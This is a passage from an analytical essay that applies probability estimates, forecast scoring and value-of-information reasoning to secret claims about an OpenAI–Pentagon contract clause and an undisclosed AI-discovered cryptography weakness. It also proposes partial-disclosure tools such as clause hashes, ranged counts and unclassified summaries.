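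Two pieces of evidence that agree can also be stronger together than they seem separately. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on legal proof, describes two witnesses who independently tell the same unusual story. Either story alone might seem invented, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same one. If a reporter had asked the Pentagon who removed the clause, before the Pentagon had spoken to OpenAI, and the answer had matched Evans's account, the two denials together would justify a ratio much higher than 6:1.

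### A trusting reader and a sceptical one

Two careful people can use this method and still end up far apart.

| Input | Trusting reader | Sceptical reader | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 3:2 | 2:3 | 2.3 times |
| Release | 1:2 | 1:5 | 2.5 times |
| Lawyer's confirmation | 1:1.1 | 1:1.5 | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's denial | 8:1 | 2:1 | 4 times |
| Pentagon's denial | 2:1 | 1.2:1 | 1.7 times |
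| Probability that the clause is absent | 92% | 18% | 51 times, in odds |

None of these figures is absurd, and the two readers disagree only moderately about most of them. But the differences all point in the same direction, so they compound when the figures are multiplied. People who generally trust a company tend to give it the benefit of the doubt at each of the five steps, and may not notice that they are doing so repeatedly.

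OpenAI's denial accounts for the largest part of the gap. If the sceptic accepted the trusting reader's figure for that item alone, the sceptic's answer would rise from 18% to 46%. The two should therefore discuss how often a company that had signed such a clause would deny it this flatly, rather than whether OpenAI is trustworthy. In past cases, Google and RSA chose careful wording over flat lies, and they could survive an embarrassing admission, as OpenAI could here. This supports a figure above the sceptic's 2:1, but a few famous cases can't justify the trusting reader's 8:1.

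### The cryptography statement

The evidence is much thinner in another recent case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They didn't name the affected algorithms and said they wouldn't publish their methods. Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the flaws only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

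The weaknesses very probably exist. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Part of the urgency may have been routine, since new purchases for these systems already had to meet a post-quantum deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But the companies also moved the conversion of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and they are unlikely to take on such expensive work just for show.

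Judging whether the threat is immediate is much harder. Earlier flaws in widely used cryptography can provide a rough prior. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a formula that software uses to check whether someone has altered a file. Nobody publicly demonstrated that the attack worked until 2017. Delays like this suggest that a new mathematical weakness is seldom dangerous at once, but AI may shorten these delays. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. An observer might start with an 80% belief that there is no immediate threat.

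The companies' assurance should hardly change this. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements to calm fears after a week of alarming warnings in which Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. They would have wanted to prevent panic equally whether the danger was remote or close, because a frank warning of a close danger might have shown attackers where to look before anyone could upgrade. If they would have given the assurance 90% of the time when the danger was remote and 80% when it was close, the ratio is about 1.1, and belief that the danger is remote rises from 80% to 82%.

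Other reassurances add little. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "valid" and agreed that there was no immediate threat. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he had learned of it from the centre's US partner through classified channels. His staff may have checked the mathematics themselves, which would make his statement useful additional evidence that the flaw is real. It is weaker evidence of how soon anybody could exploit the flaw if that judgment also came from the Americans.

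The wording is also consistent with a narrower danger. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quoted three US agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An attack that a foreign intelligence service could afford to use against a few diplomats would be immediate without being widespread, and it could expose their messages while leaving most people's bank accounts safe. Whitehouse similarly expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach.

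The outside clues mostly concern which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Websites and apps commonly use these curves to agree on secret keys. The inference was reasonable, but the NSA's rules for national security systems already excluded these curves, so the agency might have wanted them removed anyway. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several more hints. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, advised people to assume that elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were both affected. Former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that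 one standard curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to matter in practice. Some of these hints may come from the same briefings, so multiplying them together as if they were independent could overstate the evidence.

Some evidence that seemed relevant was about a different discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged it impractical. The companies and Whitehouse later said that the NSA's warning was unrelated to that research, although early coverage, including Otto's, had linked the two. The cryptographers' verdict therefore gives no reassurance about the secret findings.

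An assurance like this can be strong evidence if the company publishes enough for others to test it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. It said that neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. He thought the AES result was harder to check. Outsiders can't check the December statement by running code, because it gives them nothing to run.

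### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

Forecasters can easily misremember their estimates once they know the answer. They can prevent this by recording the exact claim, the probability, their main reasons, the date for settling the question, and the source that will settle it. For the OpenAI clause, the source would be the signed version of P00003, and the date might be 31 December 2027.

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts. In the version most people now use for yes-or-no questions, the outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if false. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

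| Forecast that the clause is absent | Score if it is absent | Score if it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (trusting reader) | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 63% (the worked estimate) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 18% (sceptical reader) | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 63% can expect to score 0.23 by saying so, but a worse 0.31 by saying 90% to sound decisive. A single result shows very little about a forecaster's skill, since the trusting reader could beat everyone here by luck. Scores become informative over dozens of questions, and only when the people being compared answered similar ones.

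A forecast about a secret document may never be checked, because the document may never be released. The simplest solution is to cancel the question if nobody has released the contract by the deadline. But OpenAI and the Pentagon have more reason to release the contract if it clears them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they release it by the deadline if the clause is absent, and a 20% chance if it is present. If the contract is released, the probability that it clears OpenAI rises from 63% to 77%. A forecaster should therefore record 77%, because the forecast will be scored only if the contract is released.

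On the same figures, the probability that the clause is absent should fall from 63% to about 56% if the deadline passes with no release. The drop is small because agencies are slow for many reasons. But the Pentagon's lawyer promised the correct document, and that promise becomes less reassuring the longer it goes unkept.

For the cryptography statement, a forecaster could estimate the chance that NIST, the NSA or either company names an affected algorithm by 1 July 2027. The forecaster could also estimate the chance that a government or a major security firm reports an attack using one of the weaknesses by then. The second forecast wouldn't fully test the companies' assurance, because a spy agency that used a weakness would try to keep it secret.

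### Whether practice helps

Practice can improve calibration, at least on questions whose answers come quickly. In an experiment that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

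Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments about world politics that US intelligence agencies sponsored for four years from 2011. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested a training module that took less than an hour and covered reference classes, among other things. It improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. People who practised more also did better, although that might partly reflect their enthusiasm.

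The tournament questions usually had clear answers within months. People judging secret contracts get far less feedback, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results give reason to doubt that skill at predicting elections would fully carry over to that work. The closest practice would be on small questions about the same subject, such as whether an agency will meet a court deadline or how much of a document it will redact. Anyone who practises on older disputes should write down an estimate before looking up the answer.

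### The objection that the numbers are made up

Nobody has measured how often a company would falsely deny a contract clause, so it is fair to object that multiplying several guesses and announcing "63%" makes ignorance look like knowledge. The calculation also leaves out any possibility the observer forgot. For example, the parties might have signed the clause with slightly different wording. OpenAI's denial would then be literally true, but its critics would still be right about what matters.

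Words have the same problem, but it is harder to notice. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had all agreed to the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

There is also evidence that fine distinctions in numerical forecasts can be real. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined 888,328 forecasts from the same geopolitical tournaments and found that rounding them into the broad categories that intelligence agencies use, such as "likely" and "very likely", made them less accurate. Those forecasters had better information and more feedback, so this doesn't show that the worked estimate is accurate to the nearest percentage point, and it is fairer to report it as "about 60%".

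Numbers are useful here mainly because they let other people find the step they disagree with. A reader who thinks the Pentagon rarely releases the wrong document can replace 1:3 with 1:10, which lowers the answer to 33%. Someone who had written only that the evidence "raises serious questions" would be much harder to correct.

A range is better than a single figure when reasonable inputs lead to very different answers, as they do for the refusal clause. It may also be enough to make a decision. If the probability that OpenAI signed the clause is anywhere between 18% and 92%, a newspaper editor who wants to be at least 95% sure before printing something as fact couldn't write that OpenAI signed it or that it didn't. The editor could report the dispute and keep asking for the document.

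Sometimes giving no estimate is better. A claim that a contract is "safe" has no probability until someone says what would count as unsafe. Outsiders also have little basis for estimating the chance that the secret cryptographic weakness completely breaks a particular algorithm, since the hints conflict and may share a source. People can often act sensibly without an estimate. Britain's cyber agency already wanted the highest-priority systems to use post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, so an organisation that hasn't started has good reason to begin whether the chance of a complete break is 5% or 50%.

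## What to ask for when the full text cannot be published

An observer who thinks a safety claim is about as likely to be true as false may not need to see the whole contract. A single clause, a date or a yes-or-no answer can be enough, and officials find a small request harder to refuse than a demand for every page. The best request is for the fact that would most improve a decision somebody has to make. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

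### What one clause is worth

Suppose a senator who is deciding whether to vote for a larger military AI programme thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplier's limits on surveillance work. The programme is worth $100 million to the public if they work and does $200 million of harm if they don't, while a no vote has a value of zero either way. These sums are invented, and harm to civil liberties is hard to price, but anyone who votes is weighing it somehow. On these figures, a yes vote loses $20 million on average (60% of $100 million minus 40% of $200 million), so the senator should vote no.

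Now suppose the senator can first learn whether the contract lets the company's filters block a lawful request that crosses a red line. Say that 90% of contracts with working limits have such a clause, and 20% of the others do. There is then a 54% chance that the clause exists and the limits work, and an 8% chance that it exists and they don't. The senator would vote yes only after seeing the clause, so the expected result is:

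0.54 × $100 million − 0.08 × $200 million = $38 million

If there is no clause, the senator still votes no. Asking the question is therefore worth $38 million on average, while knowing for certain whether the limits work would be worth $60 million.

A list of prohibited uses would be much less useful. If 95% of contracts with working limits include such a list, and 80% of contracts without working limits also do, seeing the list raises the senator's belief that the limits work from 60% to 64%. A yes vote would still lose money on average, so the list is evidence but has no value for this decision, because the senator would vote no with or without it.

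To find the smallest useful disclosure, an observer can drop any question whose possible answers would all lead to the same decision. Of the remaining questions, the best is usually the one whose answer would reveal the smallest amount of sensitive material.

An answer also has to arrive in time. Protect Democracy told the court in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records it wanted "is measured in weeks". Congress had until 30 September, unless it extended the deadline, to decide whether to renew legal protections that the government says GOLD EAGLE needs. The government's index of withheld records came on 30 October.

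### How much proof each decision needs

The senator needs to be more than 67% sure before voting yes, because wrongly trusting the supplier costs twice as much as wrongly doubting it. In general:

required probability = cost of wrongly trusting ÷ (cost of wrongly trusting + cost of wrongly doubting)

Four people could therefore accept the earlier estimate of a 63% chance that OpenAI never signed the "minimal refusal rates" clause and still act differently. The cost ratios are illustrative.

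| Decision that relies on OpenAI's denial | Cost of wrongly trusting : wrongly doubting | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| An editor prints the denial as fact | 19:1 | 95% |
| A senator votes for the programme | 2:1 | 67% |
| An employee stays on the military team | 1:1 | 50% |
| A firm keeps using ChatGPT for office work | 1:4 | 20% |

The editor and the senator should hold back, while the employee and the firm can carry on. People often confuse the estimate with the requirement. A senator who dreads mass surveillance may feel that the 63% estimate is too generous and cut it to 40%, but the 67% requirement already reflects that dread, so lowering the estimate would count it twice.

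The senator can also lower the confidence required for approval by making the decision easier to reverse. If a one-year trial would either gain or lose $80 million, the required confidence falls to 50%. At 60% confidence, the trial is worth $16 million on average, which is better than refusing outright but worse than asking about the clause first.

### Definitions, remedies and summaries

A company or agency can publish what its key terms mean, who decides whether someone has broken the rules, and what happens if they have, without revealing how the system operates. American bank regulators similarly publish their rules but keep each bank's examination rating secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, made the comparison with banks when it argued that outsiders need to know how the White House framework defines a violation.

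The framework looks easy to divide into parts that can be published and parts that can't. Axios reported that it was supposed to contain rules on cybersecurity and insider risk. Some details of those rules could help a thief, but the definition of a covered model wouldn't. The coalition letter that ARI helped to lead accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but it asked for "operational details" along with the standards and requirements. The request would have been harder to refuse without the operational details.

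Published definitions are reliable only if nothing unpublished changes them. Anyone requesting the definitions should therefore also request a signed statement that no other clause, annex or side letter narrows them.

Where officials can't release the text, they can write an unclassified summary. US law requires one when the government withholds an important opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, under GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The director of national intelligence must review each opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable, with redactions if necessary. The director can waive this to protect national security, but must then publish a statement by the attorney general that summarises the interpretation.

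Such a summary can reveal how the government reads a law without identifying anyone under surveillance. But the attorney general's department argues the government's side before the same court, so its summary may be slanted in the government's favor. A 2024 amendment requires officials to finish a review within 180 days of starting it, but sets no deadline for starting. EFF, a digital rights group, sued in April 2016 for the release of still-classified opinions. More than a year after Congress passed the original law, the government had not used it to release a single opinion written before June 2015.

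Officials are less forthcoming where no such duty applies. The U.S. government's *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026), from a suit over a Justice Department legal opinion, argued that officials could withhold the entire opinion. For OpenAI's contract, a page on how Pentagon lawyers interpret "intentionally" and "tracking" would be more useful than another excerpt.

### Counts, versions and dates

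Companies that receive secret surveillance orders may publish rough totals. PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* lists four permitted formats, which report totals in bands of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. To use narrower bands, a company must combine more kinds of order into one figure. In the format with the widest bands, the lowest is 0–999, so a company with no orders publishes the same figure as one with 900. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures, including zeros, and lost its appeal in 2023.

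An AI company could report, in ranges rather than exact numbers, how many military requests its filters refused, how many waivers it granted and how many breaches it confirmed. It should report zero waivers separately, because the difference between none and one matters more than that between 20 and 30. A company can keep the count low by issuing one waiver that covers a year of searches, so it should also publish its counting rule and the rough number of requests.

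A low count of breaches may only mean that nobody was looking. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, so it could truthfully have reported zero known breaches. Many reported near misses may reflect careful monitoring. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed incident reporting partly to catch near misses, whether or not the developer has released the model.

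Version numbers and signature dates are even easier to disclose. OpenAI and the Pentagon could list every signed version of their agreement, with its date, its length and the version it replaced. The list would show whether they ever formally signed the surveillance wording of 2 March. Axios reported at the time that they had not. The list might not settle the dispute over P00003, because a draft and a signed version can carry the same number. The parties could also hide a change in a separate memo, so the list should include every document that modifies the agreement.

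### A hash published now

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

The Pentagon could publish the hash of its signed contract today without revealing anything about the text. If it released the contract in 2030, anyone could recompute the hash, and a match would show that nobody had altered the file since 2026. Galileo tried something similar in 1610, when he circulated a jumble of letters that concealed his discovery about Saturn's shape, but Johannes Kepler rearranged most of them into a message about two moons of Mars. A hash avoids this problem because in practice nobody can find a second file with the same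 hash.

The hash doesn't prove that the file was the contract in force, or that its owner will ever release it. A dishonest company could publish hashes of several drafts and later reveal whichever draft suited it. Both parties can reduce this risk by publishing the same single hash on the day they sign, somewhere neither can edit it afterwards, such as a newspaper.

Redacting a line changes the file and therefore its hash. The parties can solve this by hashing each clause separately. An outsider could still guess a short clause by hashing thousands of possible wordings until one matched. The parties should therefore add a long random number to each clause before hashing it, and release the number only with the clause.

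The Intercept received the clause in P00003 about "minimal refusal rates" unredacted. If the Pentagon had published a hash of each clause on 6 February and later supplied the random number for that clause, reporters could have checked within minutes whether the text came from the signed version.

Hash formulas can weaken with age, as SHA-1 did. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they found don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, some of which rely on newer hash formulas. This is mildly reassuring, but the companies haven't named the affected algorithms. Publishing two hashes made with unrelated formulas takes almost no extra effort, and a forger would have to defeat both at once. Otto drew a similar lesson from the NSA's warning, that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any single one. The precaution makes particular sense when the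 hash comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, because both hold unpublished attacks.

### Release dates and protected channels

The parties can also agree in advance when to publish. OpenAI's 2025 agreement runs until June 2027, so the parties could promise to release its safety terms a year after that. The promise wouldn't show what the terms say, but it would make false statements about them riskier, because the people who made those statements may still be in their jobs when the text comes out. When US officials classify a document, they set a date or event for declassification, but the release can be 25 years away and later officials can often delay it further. A useful promise would require a public explanation for any delay.

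If nothing can be published for years, staff need a lawful way to report problems to someone with clearance. American intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. If it seems credible, the head of the agency must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within a week. In August 2019 an inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks past the deadline, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

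A lack of reports through such a reporting channel is reassuring only if staff know about the channel and trust it. An agency could publish how many people it has told about the channel and the approximate number of reports it received, given as a range. A senator could ask whether OpenAI's engineers at combatant commands have such a channel.

### Who can ask for what

Legislators have the most power to obtain the text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose classified information it holds, and the president then has five days to object in writing. Under a provision reproduced by CustomsMobile, members of the relevant committees can also ask a nine-member advisory board to review a refusal to declassify, but the board can only make recommendations. It may be quicker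 to use a line in a spending bill to require the Pentagon to say whether OpenAI's filters may block lawful requests.

Journalists and campaign groups can copy Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026). It lists the framework's text, the participants and the legal authority as separate items, so a good reason for withholding one doesn't excuse withholding them all. It also asks for the agencies' search terms, which would show whether they searched properly. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the declarations that supported the group's request for a fast response, including those from Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press.

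Comparisons between companies can help too. The Intercept (2026) has OpenAI's contract for classified networks and is waiting for its competitors' contracts, which could show whether OpenAI's terms really are stricter.

Employees can ask their company to let a few elected colleagues with the right clearance read the contract and answer one agreed question about it. Customers can ask for a warranty, which is a promise in their own contract that a particular public statement is true. If the statement is false, they can sue, so the company's lawyers will probably check it before signing.

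Smaller AI developers mainly need to know which models the framework covers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left these developers out of the August briefings. Allied governments can ask whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them, a question Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions*. Citizens have the least leverage, but a representative's office will find it harder to send a form letter in reply to one exact question than to a general complaint about secrecy.

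### Objections to partial disclosure

Officials often argue that an adversary can piece together secrets from harmless fragments. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and the Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). In 2018, for example, a student noticed that a public map of runs recorded by the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases abroad. Reporters identified AT&T in the NSA's files the same way, partly by matching the repair date of a cable.

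These cases involved places and dates, which are easy to match with other records. The objection to publishing exact counts, lists of sites and the names of trusted partners is therefore fairly strong. Giving wider ranges or publishing later reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The objection is much weaker for a definition or a ban, which contains little that an adversary could match.

The argument is also easy to abuse, because an agency can make it about almost any fragment and outsiders can't check it without seeing the other fragments. David Pozen argued in 2005 that courts should examine such claims more closely. A judge can ask the agency to explain in private which fragments would combine and what they would reveal.

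Companies reasonably worry that the public will misread partial figures. A company that reports 40 incidents may look worse than a competitor that keeps no records. Common counting rules would help, but only if every company has to report. Some officials may also fear that developers will stop volunteering for reviews if their secrets could come out. This is a good reason to protect what developers submit, but not to withhold a blank copy of the agreement they sign.

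Critics object that partial disclosure lets a speaker pick the flattering parts. The person asking can address this by choosing the clause, which also makes a refusal more informative. Almost every company would refuse to publish a whole military contract, so that refusal barely changes the senator's 60% confidence that the limits work. But suppose the senator asks only whether the company's filters may block lawful requests, and a company with working limits would refuse to answer 30% of the time, while one without them would refuse 80% of the time. A refusal should then lower the senator's confidence to 36%.
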